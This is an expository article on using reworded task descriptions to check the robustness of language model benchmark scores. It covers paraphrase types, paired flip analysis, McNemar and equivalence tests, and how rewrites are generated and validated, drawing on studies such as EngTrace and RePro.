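# Paraphrased task descriptions as a robustness check on language model benchmarks

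## What a paraphrased benchmark is and what it is meant to test

A language model benchmark is a fixed collection of problems that researchers use to measure and compare models. Each problem has a task description (also called the problem statement or prompt), which tells the model what to do, and either a known correct answer or a program that tests the model's output. Most benchmarks word each problem only one way. A paraphrase set is a second copy of the collection in which every description is reworded but the answers and tests are unchanged. These days, a language model usually writes the new descriptions. Researchers run the same models on both copies to see whether the scores agree.

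### From a task description to a score

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) uses the common multiple-choice set-up, in which the model receives a question with four numbered options. The researchers take the option number to which the model gives the highest probability and compare it with the answer key. Programming benchmarks use tests instead. In SWE-bench, a widely used one, a model receives the text of a bug report or feature request from a public software project and changes the code. The task counts as solved if the accompanying tests then pass. In both cases, each problem is scored 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average.

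An average over a limited number of problems has a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the *n* problems as a random draw from an imaginary larger pool, which gives a score *s* a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a score of 60% on 100 problems, this is 4.9 percentage points. The standard error accounts for chance in which problems were selected, but not in how they were worded.

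Benchmark authors have decent reasons to use only one wording. If every laboratory runs the same text, a difference in scores must come from the models or from how the laboratories ran them. Running ten wordings would also take ten times as much compute, and someone would have to check that all ten still have the same answer. Often the text already exists, as with SWE-bench, whose problems are issues that programmers had posted on GitHub. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) observe in *RealSWE* that the benchmarks descended from SWE-bench generally keep a single canonical issue description for each task.

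### Three ways to reword one problem

The technical form of one classic problem is "Given a complete weighted graph, find a minimum-weight Hamiltonian cycle." A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. It is complete if a line joins every pair of points, and weighted if each line has a number. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the lines that passes through every point exactly once. A minimum-weight cycle is one whose lines have the smallest sum of numbers.

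A **same-level paraphrase** changes the wording of a task description but keeps its register, so it is no easier to follow than the original. An example is *in a complete graph with weighted edges, determine the Hamiltonian circuit of least total weight*.

A **plain-language version** replaces the technical terms with everyday ones and keeps every condition: *given the distances between all pairs of cities, find the shortest round trip that visits each city once.* *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) gives an instance with four cities, where the distances are 8 miles between cities 1 and 2, 14 between 1 and 3, 13 between 1 and 4, 6 between 2 and 3, 15 between 2 and 4, and 3 between 3 and 4. The three different round trips are 30, 40 and 48 miles long. The shortest goes from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1, and it is the correct answer whether the problem is described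 in terms of Hamiltonian cycles or a holiday.

An **underspecified version** also uses everyday words but leaves out conditions, such as *find a good route through these cities*. The reader can't tell whether the trip must end where it began, or whether "good" means short, quick or scenic. On this small map, the shortest one-way trip is 17 miles and visits the cities in the same order as the shortest round trip. On a larger map the two orders can differ, and a script that grades against the round-trip answer would then mark a sensible reply wrong. If a score falls on descriptions like this one, the everyday vocabulary may not be the cause. In experiments on coding tasks, missing information hurt performance more than informal style did.

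The plain-language version is almost exactly the popular statement of the travelling salesman problem, one of the most studied problems in computer science, so a model has very likely seen that wording many times in training. Duchnowski and colleagues call the city wording the "textbook" one. They compared it with everyday problems that have the same mathematics, such as ordering a day's tasks to minimise the time spent switching between them, or seating diplomats at a round table so that neighbours get along. Given one worked example, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 34.7% of the city problems, and its score was 8.3 points lower on average across three disguised versions. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell 14.0 points, from 28.7%.

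Results for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, were less consistent. It did 12 points worse on the disguised route problems, but about as well on disguised versions of another famous problem, the knapsack problem, as on the textbook version. Its written reasoning included some form of the textbook problem's name about 70% of the time. When the researchers gave the other models a hint with that name, the gap persisted in most conditions, so failure to recognise the problem cannot fully explain it.

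Both sides of that comparison use ordinary words, so the study shows that scores can differ by 8 to 14 points between plain descriptions of the same problem. It does not compare technical wording with plain wording. Replacing "Hamiltonian cycle" with "shortest round trip" changes both how technical and how familiar the text is, so a change in score could come from either or both.

### Three purposes, three readings of the same fall

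Suppose a model scores 60% on the original descriptions and 55% on the reworded ones. How to interpret the 5-point drop depends on why the descriptions were reworded.

Some researchers paraphrase benchmarks to find out whether scores depend on wording at all. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) object that benchmarks use a single phrasing to represent all the ways of asking the same question. On this view, if a model scores 60% on the original wording and 55% on a paraphrase, neither is the true score. Both come from the range of scores that equally good wordings would produce, and evaluations should report that range. A rise to 65% would be the same kind of evidence as the drop to 55%. Same-level paraphrases suit this purpose best because they keep difficulty and vocabulary roughly the same.

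Other researchers suspect contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model that has seen a question with its answer may recall the answer instead of solving the problem, and new wording might disturb the recall. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, gives this as the motive for re-testing. Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, treat a steady fall in accuracy as the wording moves further from the original as a sign of memorisation. On this view, the 60% score is inflated and the 55% score is closer to the model's true accuracy, though it may still be too high because the model may recall some answers despite the new wording. A rise in accuracy would not support the suspicion. Plain-language versions are poorly suited to this test because plain wording can be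 more familiar to the model than the original, as it probably is in the city example.

The remaining purpose is to predict how well a model will perform for users who do not write like benchmark authors. Kim and colleagues compared 718 opening requests that real developers had typed to coding agents (programs in which a language model edits software by itself) with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench. About 87% of the real requests were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark texts were formal. In addition, 88% of the real requests contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark texts. If the lower score comes from a test that imitates such users, then the 60% score is not inflated but is a fair figure for people who write careful issue reports, and 55% is a forecast for everyone else. However, the casual writers in this study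 were software developers. They wrote loosely and left things out, which is different from lacking the technical vocabulary.

The same 5-point difference could be measurement error, a sign of unintended cheating, or a problem with how well the model serves users. A researcher needs more than one reworded copy to tell these apart. Several paraphrases at the same level show how much the score varies anyway. A benchmark too new to have entered the training data helps test for memorisation. There is no real substitute for descriptions that users wrote when testing how well the model serves them.

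### Paired comparison and flips

A difference between two averages also throws away most of what the experiment recorded. Because both copies contain the same problems, a researcher can go through them one by one and check whether the model solved each problem in both wordings, in one, or in neither. This is a paired comparison. A problem that the model gets right in one wording and wrong in the other is a flip. Here are invented results for 100 tasks:

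| | Solved in plain wording | Failed in plain wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in technical wording | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Failed in technical wording | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The model failed 12 tasks it had passed before and passed 7 it had failed before. Its score fell by 5 points, but the outcome changed on 19 tasks, nearly a fifth of the total.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Miller gives the formulas for two models on the same questions, and they work equally well for one model on two wordings. If the 60% and 55% scores are treated as unrelated, their difference has a standard error of 7.0 points. Miller's paired formula uses the difference on each question (here −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise), which reduces the standard error to 4.4 points. The 95% interval still runs from about −13.5 to +3.5, which includes zero. If each of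 the 19 flips were a fair coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time. With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from roughly −7.7 to −2.3, which excludes zero. Studies that compare many models at once need a further correction, because some pairs will look different by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to that case.

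Real experiments also show that accuracy can change little while many individual answers flip between right and wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks several times each and compared the outcome on the original wording with the most frequent outcome across the rewordings. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy moved by less than half a point, but the two outcomes disagreed on 16.5% of the questions. A few of these disagreements may be between a wrong answer and no answer, because the graders also had a label for "not attempted". Translation can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 questions in two languages. Language had no significant effect on accuracy overall, but each model got between 13.6% and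 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some flips occur even when the same description is run twice. The number of these flips is the noise floor. Faghih and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues both switched the randomness off. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance of the score, and recommends running each question several times and averaging the results.

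Thakur and colleagues use flips to calculate a best and a worst case. The best case counts a problem as solved if the model solves it in any wording, and the worst case only if the model solves it in all of them. In the invented example, the best case is 67% and the worst case is 48%, compared with the reported 60%. The gap tends to widen as wordings are added, because each one gives the model another chance to fail by chance or get lucky. Thakur and colleagues found an average gap of 74.7 points with about 20 rewordings per problem, which is not comparable to the gap from a study with one or two.

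### Earlier work and the 2024 call for several prompts

Researchers used rewording to test language models before today's chatbots existed. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) pointed out that a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored because the wording of the query doesn't suit it, and tried paraphrased queries to fix this. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*, a tool that generates large numbers of test cases by filling slots in sentence templates. Its tests included invariance tests, which make a change that should not affect the answer. For example, swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment classifier in 20.8% of cases. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 paraphrased fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 kinds of fact in *Measuring and Improving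 Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, and found poor consistency in every model they tried.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested on a large scale the argument that benchmarks should use several wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues noted that three prominent benchmarks, MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, each used one instruction template per task, a fixed text into which the questions are inserted. They had GPT-3.5 write an average of more than 200 alternative templates per task, removed the incorrect ones by hand (roughly 10% to 16%), and ran up to 16 openly available models on 25 tasks. For 15 of those tasks, they found two valid templates that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. One model, T0pp, came first on a task under one template and ninth under another.

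Small edits sometimes changed scores a lot. Falcon-7B fell from 81% to 19% when "contain" became "have" in an instruction to write a word without a given letter. Such large changes were extreme cases, and most one-word edits moved most models by a few points. The models were also small and weak by current standards. Another 14 tasks, with templates that people wrote after the models were trained, showed the same instability, so it is unlikely that templates leaking into the training data caused it. All of these edits reworded simple instructions without making them simpler or more technical, and there was no technical vocabulary to remove.

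Mizrahi and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with different measures for different uses. A developer who builds an application around a fixed instruction can search for the template that works best with a given model, so the relevant measure is the model's highest score across templates, checked on fresh examples. For a company presenting a new model, they recommend the average across templates, because the company cannot control what people will type into it.

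## How the reworded versions are written and checked

A paired comparison only makes sense if both wordings have the same correct answer, and a rewriter can change the answer by dropping one word. For example, an invented engineering question might read *An open tank holds water 2 metres deep. Find the gauge pressure at the bottom.* Gauge pressure excludes the pressure of the atmosphere, so the answer is about 19.6 kilopascals. The rewriter might produce *A tank without a lid contains 2 metres of water. What is the pressure at its base?* A model that includes the atmosphere will reply 120.9 kilopascals, which is correct for the new question. The answer key still has 19.6, so the reply is marked wrong and the model looks sensitive to wording.

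The opposite failure is a rewrite that hardly differs from the original. *An open tank contains water 2 metres deep. Determine the gauge pressure at the bottom* changes only two verbs, so the correct answer stays the same. But it tests almost nothing, because a model that had memorised the original would probably recognise it. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Answer, Different Reasons* that a rewriter without guidance tends to restate a question nearly word for word, and that such a copy would "measure nothing".

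Rewriters told to preserve everything tend to copy the original wording, but telling them to change everything makes them likely to lose a condition of the task. Researchers therefore combine a written instruction with several rounds of checking.

### Instructions to the rewriter

Sun and colleagues study whether models give the same reasoning in different languages. To see how much the reasoning varies within one language, they had Claude Opus 4.6 reword English questions in English. They told it to change sentence structure, word order and vocabulary, "sharing as little surface wording with the original as the language allows". It had to keep the meaning and scope, every number, unit, symbol, variable, equation and name, and the exact quantity or decision that the question asks for. It could not add or remove information, give hints, answer the question, or make it "easier or harder". In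 a related instruction for single sentences, they also told it not to return the sentence unchanged.

In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), the rewriter, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has to disguise each programming problem until a panel of other models fails to solve it. The benchmark pairs problems that have a fast known solution with close relatives that are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method for them. For example, colouring the points of a graph so that no two joined points match is easy with two colours and NP-complete with three. The rewriter may change the story and the order of the information, or add true conditions that do not affect the answer. It must keep the correct output the same for every possible input, and it must not change the input and output formats, the numerical limits or the tie-breaking rules. If it cannot make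 a problem harder without making it unclear, it has to "make a smaller edit".

Both instructions protect the numbers and what the problem asks for. Sun and colleagues also protect symbols and equations but let the other words change, which should yield same-level paraphrases. Sayeedi and colleagues forbid the name of any algorithm and words such as "tree", "matching" and "knapsack", and tell the rewriter to "Describe structure through its mechanics instead". That moves the text somewhat closer to a plain-language version. However, the rewriting is also meant to make models fail, and the finished statements average 378 words, far longer than ordinary contest problems. A lower score on them could come from the missing terms, the way the problem is disguised or the length.

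Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, went further and asked for a mathematics question that is "entirely new in form, wording, and surface meaning". Their rewriter changes the story and the quantities and keeps only the underlying method. For example, it turned a question about the price per page of 2 notebooks with 50 pages each that cost $5 together into one about the price per sheet of 4 sketchbooks with 80 sheets each that cost $16 together. Both answers happen to be 5 cents, but changing the quantities could have changed the answer. The rewrite is therefore a new problem of the same kind and cannot be part of a paraphrase set.

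Studies also differ in how much they tell the rewriter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, tested whether a better-organised statement helps a model to solve a problem. They gave the rewriter the problem text but withheld the answer and the tests, so that the solution could not leak into the new wording. Sayeedi and colleagues told their rewriter which algorithm solves each problem, reasoning that its job was to write, not to solve. The ban on algorithm names therefore also guards against leaks.

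### Scripted checks

The cheapest way to check the rewordings is with a script. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) used a particularly strict one in *EngTrace*, a benchmark built from 150 templates for engineering problems. Each template is a program that fills in different numbers and computes the solution. Problems from one template often share their wording, so a model might recognise the wording and recall a method associated with it. To test this, Gull and colleagues had Mistral Large 3 reword three problems from each template, 450 in all. They chose this model because it belongs to none of the model families they were testing.

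The script first checks that the rewrite contains the same numbers as the original, each appearing the same number of times, in any order. It also checks that the rewrite keeps every technical token, such as a symbol, formula or acronym, and the labels of the question's parts. It checks the length and rejects any introductory remark by the rewriter. To remove near copies, it rejects rewrites whose word similarity to the original is above 0.75. The rewriter gets up to three attempts per problem. If it introduces symbols that are not in the original, the original notation is restored.

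None of these checks would detect the missing word "gauge" in the tank example if "gauge" was not on the list of technical tokens, since the number, the unit and the length would all pass. A similarity limit even makes the faulty version more likely to pass, because dropping a word makes the text less similar to the original.

Scripts can check programming benchmarks more thoroughly because they can run code. Sayeedi and colleagues run a reference solver, a program they have checked by hand, on every worked example in the rewritten statement. If the rewriter has changed a value in an example, the solver's output does not match the one given. When the rewriter adds a condition, the script checks that it excludes none of the original inputs. Then a model from outside the panel has to solve the rewritten problem and pass a basic set of tests, as evidence that the statement still contains enough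 information. These checks test what the text asks for, so they work even when the vocabulary has changed completely, but they will pass a rewrite that differs from the original only in a case that no test covers.

### A second model as validator

Scripts cannot judge meaning, so many teams have another language model compare the original and reworded versions. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was not one of the models under test, to flag changes in meaning, added or missing conditions, changes in the form of the answer, and leaked solutions.

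Sayeedi and colleagues gave their validator, GPT-5.6 Luna, a grading checklist with four criteria. The validator compares the rewrite with the original without solving the problem, scores the rewrite from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and writes one sentence justifying each score.

| Criterion | What the validator judges | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| G1, unambiguity | Whether only one reasonable reading is possible | 4 |
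| G2, completeness | Whether all limits, formats, tie-break rules and special cases are there | 4 |
| G3, faithfulness | Whether the task is the same for every possible input | 5 |
| G4, naturalness | Whether a person might have written it | 3 |

Only faithfulness requires full marks, so a rewrite may be a little clumsy but may not change the task even slightly. A rewrite must also pass every scripted check and meet all four minimum scores, so high scores cannot make up for a failed check. Sayeedi and colleagues used a validator from a different company than the rewriter, because a model may score text from its own family too highly. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-Max both to rewrite the problems and to screen them for ambiguity and contradictions. If the model misreads a problem while rewriting it, it could repeat the mistake while checking, although later steps in their procedure do not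 depend on that model alone.

A rejected rewrite usually leads to another attempt. Zhang and colleagues allowed a fixed number of retries. Sayeedi and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.3-Codex, explain what was wrong and suggest changes, but this model could neither write the final text nor approve it. Retrying keeps problems that would otherwise be dropped, but it also gives an imperfect validator more chances to accept a faulty rewrite. Suppose the rewriter gets a particular problem wrong every time, and the validator misses one such error in ten. After one attempt there is a 10% chance that a faulty version enters the set. With up to three independent attempts the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

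### Review by people

Human review comes last because it is the most expensive check. In EngTrace, an expert in the relevant branch of engineering compared each pair that had passed every script and kept it only if the rewrite posed the same problem, had the same answer and added nothing. The experts rejected 39 of these 314 pairs. In most of the 39, the rewrite had lost or altered a qualifier in a way that changed the physics or the quantity asked for, as in the tank example. Only one expert judged each pair, so disagreement between experts could not be measured.

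Some subjects leave even less room for loose wording. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) tests models on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that an algorithm's output changes very little when one person's data changes. Algorithms achieve this by adding random noise. In many of the questions, the guarantee holds if the noise has the scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the result and ε is the permitted loss of privacy. The matching trick question uses Δ/(2ε), which is too little noise. If a rewriter drops the 2, the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes".

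Sayeedi and colleagues had three undergraduates with experience in programming contests compare 480 rewritten statements with the originals. The undergraduates gave 0 to a rewrite that changed the task or contained an error, 1 to one that was faithful but close to the original, and 2 to one that was faithful and substantially different. They had to give 0 if they doubted that a rewrite was faithful. By majority vote, 20 statements (4.2%) received a 0, 147 (31%) received a 1 and 313 (65%) received a 2. The procedure was designed to disguise the originals, but some of the close rewrites were deliberate, because the rewriter worked at three intensities and the lightest called for only a small change.

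The 20 faulty statements were removed, but the 480 were a sample from a benchmark of 2,114 statements. If the unread statements have the same error rate, roughly 70 faulty ones remain.

Researchers usually report how much reviewers disagree. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 240 rewrites as legal or illegal, where a legal rewrite keeps the meaning, the conditions, the goal and the form of the answer, and doesn't hint at the answer. The two gave the same label in 95.0% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret by itself, because if almost all rewrites are legal, two people who label nearly everything legal without checking will also agree nearly all the time.

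Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It is defined as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For the 240 rewrites kappa was 0.72, which people usually regard as good.

The two figures also give a rough idea of how many rewrites were faulty. Solving the formula for p_e gives about 0.82. If both people used the label "illegal" about equally often, each must have applied it to about a tenth of the rewrites. One split that fits is 210 rewrites that both considered legal, 18 that both considered illegal and 12 on which they disagreed. All 240 had already passed the scripted rules and the review by GPT-4o, so the automatic checks seem to have let a fair number of faulty rewrites through.

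Zhang and colleagues also break the figures down by type of rewrite, with 80 of each. In decomposition, the rewriter spells out the intermediate goals of a problem, and the two people agreed on every item. In concept reduction, it removes incidental detail and may move towards symbols. Agreement there was 91.2% but kappa was only 0.34. The low kappa is less worrying because illegal labels were rare, so chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. Typed reformulation turns a problem into a different kind of question, for example a command into a question about the outcome. It had 93.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.82, and the same calculation suggests that each person considered about a fifth of these rewrites illegal. Typed reformulation changes problems the most and also seems to go wrong most often, although a sample of 80 is small.

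In one published example of typed reformulation, the original question asks how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. The rewrite turns it into something like a policy assessment and adds details to the scenario. GPT-4o-mini answered the original correctly and the rewrite incorrectly, but it is hard to say whether the rewrite was still the same task.

### How often a rewrite changes the task

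Counts of discarded items give a rough idea of how often a rewrite goes wrong. EngTrace and Sayeedi and colleagues provide such figures, as do Kim and colleagues, whose RealSWE coding benchmark went from 403 tasks to 381.

| Set | Filter | Before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngTrace, Gull and colleagues | Scripts, up to three attempts | 450 | 314 | 30.2% |
| EngTrace, Gull and colleagues | Engineering experts | 314 | 275 | 12.4% |
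| RealSWE, Kim and colleagues | Filtering of the tasks | 403 | 381 | 5.5% |
| Sample of hardened statements, Sayeedi and colleagues | Three student reviewers | 480 | 460 | 4.2% |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The 30.2% in the first row mostly counts rewrites that broke the rules on technical tokens, and some of those may have kept the task the same. The second and last rows are the most informative because people read rewrites that had already passed automatic checks. They found a changed task in 12.4% and 4.2% of cases, and the estimate of about a tenth for Zhang and colleagues lies between those rates. The two rates may differ because of the subject, the strictness of the reviewers, or the code that Sayeedi and colleagues could run before anyone read the text.

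Even the lower rate can distort effects of the size researchers are looking for. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems regardless of wording. If 12.4% of the rewrites ask for something else, and the original answer key marks the model wrong on all of them, its score falls to about 52.6%. At 4.2%, it falls to about 57.5%. A researcher who skipped the human review could therefore see a drop of 2.5 to 7.4 points that has nothing to do with the model.

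### Rewriting that also changes the answer

The risk is greater when the rewriter produces a new problem that needs a new answer. Zhou and colleagues tested three older automatic methods on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). Auto-Dataset generates similar questions from existing ones. VarBench replaces the numbers in a problem with variables, draws new values and computes the answer with a small program. ITD rewrites the text but is supposed to keep the numerical relations and the calculation, so it comes closest to rewording.

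On GSM8K, the reference answer was correct for 87.1% of the items from Auto-Dataset, 89.1% from ITD and 95.1% from VarBench. On MATH, it was correct for 80.0%, 81.2% and 87.4%. For Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct answers fell from about 90% at the two easiest levels to between 75% and 80% at the two hardest. Between 89% and 100% of the problem statements were clear and solvable at every level, so the decline came from answers that did not match their problems.

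A benchmark with these errors underrates strong models, because correct solutions to hard problems are marked wrong whenever the reference answer is wrong. The errors also become more frequent on the problems that separate strong models from weak ones. These rates do not carry over directly to paraphrase sets, which keep the original numbers and answers. The ITD result is still a warning, because almost a fifth of its MATH items had wrong answers even though the method is meant to preserve the calculation.

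RePro replaces a model's judgement with a proof. One model rewrites the problem, and another translates it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Qwen3-Max then compares the translation with the problem three times, and a single objection is enough to reject it. A model trained to write proofs gets up to three attempts, and Lean checks the result. The procedure copies the answer from the proof only after this check succeeds. All the remaining items had a clear problem and a correct answer, and a human audit of 2,400 items from RePro and the older methods agreed with the automatic verdicts. The perfect score follows largely from the design, because everything without a verified proof is discarded. The proof also covers only the Lean version, and a language model still judges whether that version matches the English text.

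### Which problems drop out

Filtering makes the remaining rewrites more reliable, but it also changes which problems are in the set. In EngTrace, the 275 surviving pairs come from 114 of the 150 templates. Gull and colleagues report that most of the missing templates are bound to formulas and dropped out because the rewriter failed to keep their technical tokens in place.

Technical problem descriptions are difficult to reword. One of the benchmark's questions asks for the viscosity of a gas at 430 kelvin, names the Chapman-Enskog equation and prints it, lists three parameters with their symbols and units, and specifies the unit of the answer. The rule on technical tokens protects almost all of this, so a rewriter that follows it can change only a few ordinary words, and the result may be too similar to the original to pass the similarity limit. A story about a queue or a water tank gives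 the rewriter much more freedom. The filter therefore favours problems that are already mostly ordinary prose and is most likely to remove the most technical ones.

The procedure in RePro keeps easier problems more often than harder ones. It retained 88.3% of the GSM8K problems. On MATH it retained 92.2%, 75.8%, 73.9%, 57.1% and 33.7%, from the easiest level to the hardest. In a trial with 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition, it retained none. Most of this loss is weak evidence about the quality of the rewrites, since a good problem is also dropped if the proof-writing model cannot prove its answer. Zhou and colleagues kept drawing new problems until they had about 200 at each level, but those at the hardest level are ones that a fairly small proof-writing model could handle, so they are probably easier than the average problem at that level. The solvability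 check used by Sayeedi and colleagues may have a similar effect, because it removes every rewrite that the outside model fails to solve, including faithful ones.

A paired comparison remains fair after filtering because both wordings lose the same problems, but the result applies only to the remaining problems. With little extra work, researchers can check how much this matters by also running the models on the original wording of the discarded problems. If scores on those are much lower, the remaining problems are easier than the full benchmark.

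A check that technical tokens are preserved is unsuitable for plain-language versions, because it requires every symbol, formula and acronym to stay in place, and a plain-language version is meant to replace them. A script like the one for EngTrace would reject a successful plain version of the viscosity question and accept one that was no plainer than the original. Plain-language versions need checks that do not depend on vocabulary, such as running a reference solver on the examples or asking an expert whether an answer to one version would also be right for the other.

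## Paraphrase checks by the authors of technical benchmarks

Some researchers who publish a technical benchmark also run a small paraphrase check, usually described in an appendix, to address the suspicion that contamination explains the scores. They usually report that the scores hardly changed after rewording. EngTrace and DPrivBench, the engineering and privacy benchmarks from the previous section, both include such a check. In each, the new wording is as technical as the old, so the results concern same-level paraphrases.

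If a score hardly changes under paraphrase, the wording may make little difference to the model, or the check may include too few problems to reveal an effect. A few short calculations help distinguish the two cases.

### What a small check can show

In one hypothetical check, researchers reword 50 problems, and the model fails 3 it had solved and solves 7 it had failed. In another, they reword 275 problems, and the model fails 12 it had solved and solves 8 it had failed.

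Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the losses and *c* the gains. The change in the score is *d* = (*c* − *b*)/*n*. For problems marked right or wrong, Miller's paired formula for the standard error comes down almost exactly to

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Problems with the same outcome in both wordings only add to *n*. The results, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Invented check | 50 pairs | 275 pairs |
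|---|---|---|
| Losses and gains | 3 and 7 | 12 and 8 |
| Change in score | +8.0 | −1.5 |
| Standard error | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% interval | −4.2 to +20.2 | −4.6 to +1.7 |
| 90% interval | −2.2 to +18.2 | −4.1 to +1.2 |
| p-value, McNemar's test | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Smallest detectable difference | 17.4 | 4.5 |

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the flips. If the wording made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Ten tosses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly 34% of the time, and twenty tosses split 12 to 8 or more unevenly 50% of the time. The coin-toss calculation for the 100 invented tasks in the first section was this test. When there are many flips, researchers often calculate (*b* − *c*)²/(*b*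 + *c*) as a shortcut and call the change significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84.

"No significant change" would be a true description of both invented results, but the first check is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 20, while the second largely rules out a change of more than 5. The first check could hardly have produced a significant result, because with ten flips it needed a split of at least 9 to 1, a change of 16 points. A split of 8 to 2 has a p-value of 0.11.

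An equivalence test suits the researchers' claim better. McNemar's test starts by assuming that nothing changed, and a small sample makes that assumption hard to reject. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the score moved by at least some margin, such as 5 points, and the researchers need enough data to reject that. They run two one-sided tests, one against a fall of 5 points or more and one against a rise of 5 points or more. At the 5% level, both (*d* + 5)/SE and (5 − *d*)/SE have to exceed 1.645. The check with 275 pairs passes, with values of 2.2 and 4.0, and the check with 50 pairs fails, with 2.1 and −0.5. Equivalently, the 90% interval has to lie entirely between −5 and +5. It is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

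The last row of the table gives the smallest difference that a check of this size would detect 80% of the time. It is 2.80 times the standard error, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. For the first check, it is 17 points. A check like that one would miss a true 10-point drop nearly two times in three, so "no significant drop" on 50 problems is weak evidence that a score carries over to other wordings.

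### EngTrace

EngTrace covers chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Gull and colleagues ran eleven models on the 275 pairs that had passed checks by their scripts and experts, with the same prompt, settings and scoring for both wordings. A response scores 1 if every requested value is right, 0.5 if only some are, and 0 otherwise.

The 275 pairs come from 114 templates, with at most three pairs from each. Problems from one template often need the same derivation with different numbers, so a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong, and the pairs are not independent. Gull and colleagues therefore treat the template as the unit of analysis. To get an interval, they draw templates at random with replacement, recalculate the average change, and repeat this 10,000 times. For the p-value, they use a sign-flip test, in which they randomly reverse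 the signs of the templates' changes 100,000 times and count how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one.

McNemar's test does not account for this grouping, so it can make a difference look more certain than it is. Gull and colleagues compared the eleven models with each other on the full benchmark of 2,250 problems. McNemar's test detected a difference in 45 of the 55 pairs, while the sign-flip test on templates detected a difference in 36 pairs.

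The table shows how each model's score changed with the new wording, in percentage points. Gull and colleagues give the smallest detectable difference for two models and say it is at most 4.4 points for the others. The figures marked "about" are rough estimates from the width of the published 95% intervals. The same method gives 6.1 and 7.0 for the two models with published values of 5.2 and 7.9.

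| Model | Change | 90% interval | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.9 | about 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −1.1 | −2.2 to −0.3 | about 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −1.3 | −2.6 to −0.2 | about 2.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −1.1 | −2.6 to +0.4 | about 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −1.3 | −2.8 to 0.0 | about 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.5 | −0.9 to +2.1 | about 2.6 |
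| GLM-5.3 | +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.9 | about 2.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | +2.5 | +0.7 to +4.6 | about 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0 | −2.6 to +2.3 | about 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | −3.6 | −7.3 to −0.2 | 5.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +1.8 | −2.3 to +5.9 | 7.9 |

Five scores fell, five rose and one stayed the same. The average change is −0.3 points, so there is no sign that rewording hurts models in general.

The result for Muse Glimmer 30B shows why a correction for multiple tests is necessary. Its 95% interval, +0.4 to +5.1, excludes zero, but any of the eleven tests could produce such a result by chance. Gull and colleagues used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. The corrected p-value for Muse Glimmer 30B is 0.53, so the uncorrected value was about 0.048. The corrected values for the other ten models are all 1.

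For nine models, the 90% interval for the change in score lies within 5 points of zero, so the equivalence test supports the claim that wording matters little. This is much stronger evidence than the lack of significant changes. The other two models fail the test because Qwen3-235B-2507's score may have fallen by up to 7 points and gpt-oss-20b's may have risen by up to 6.

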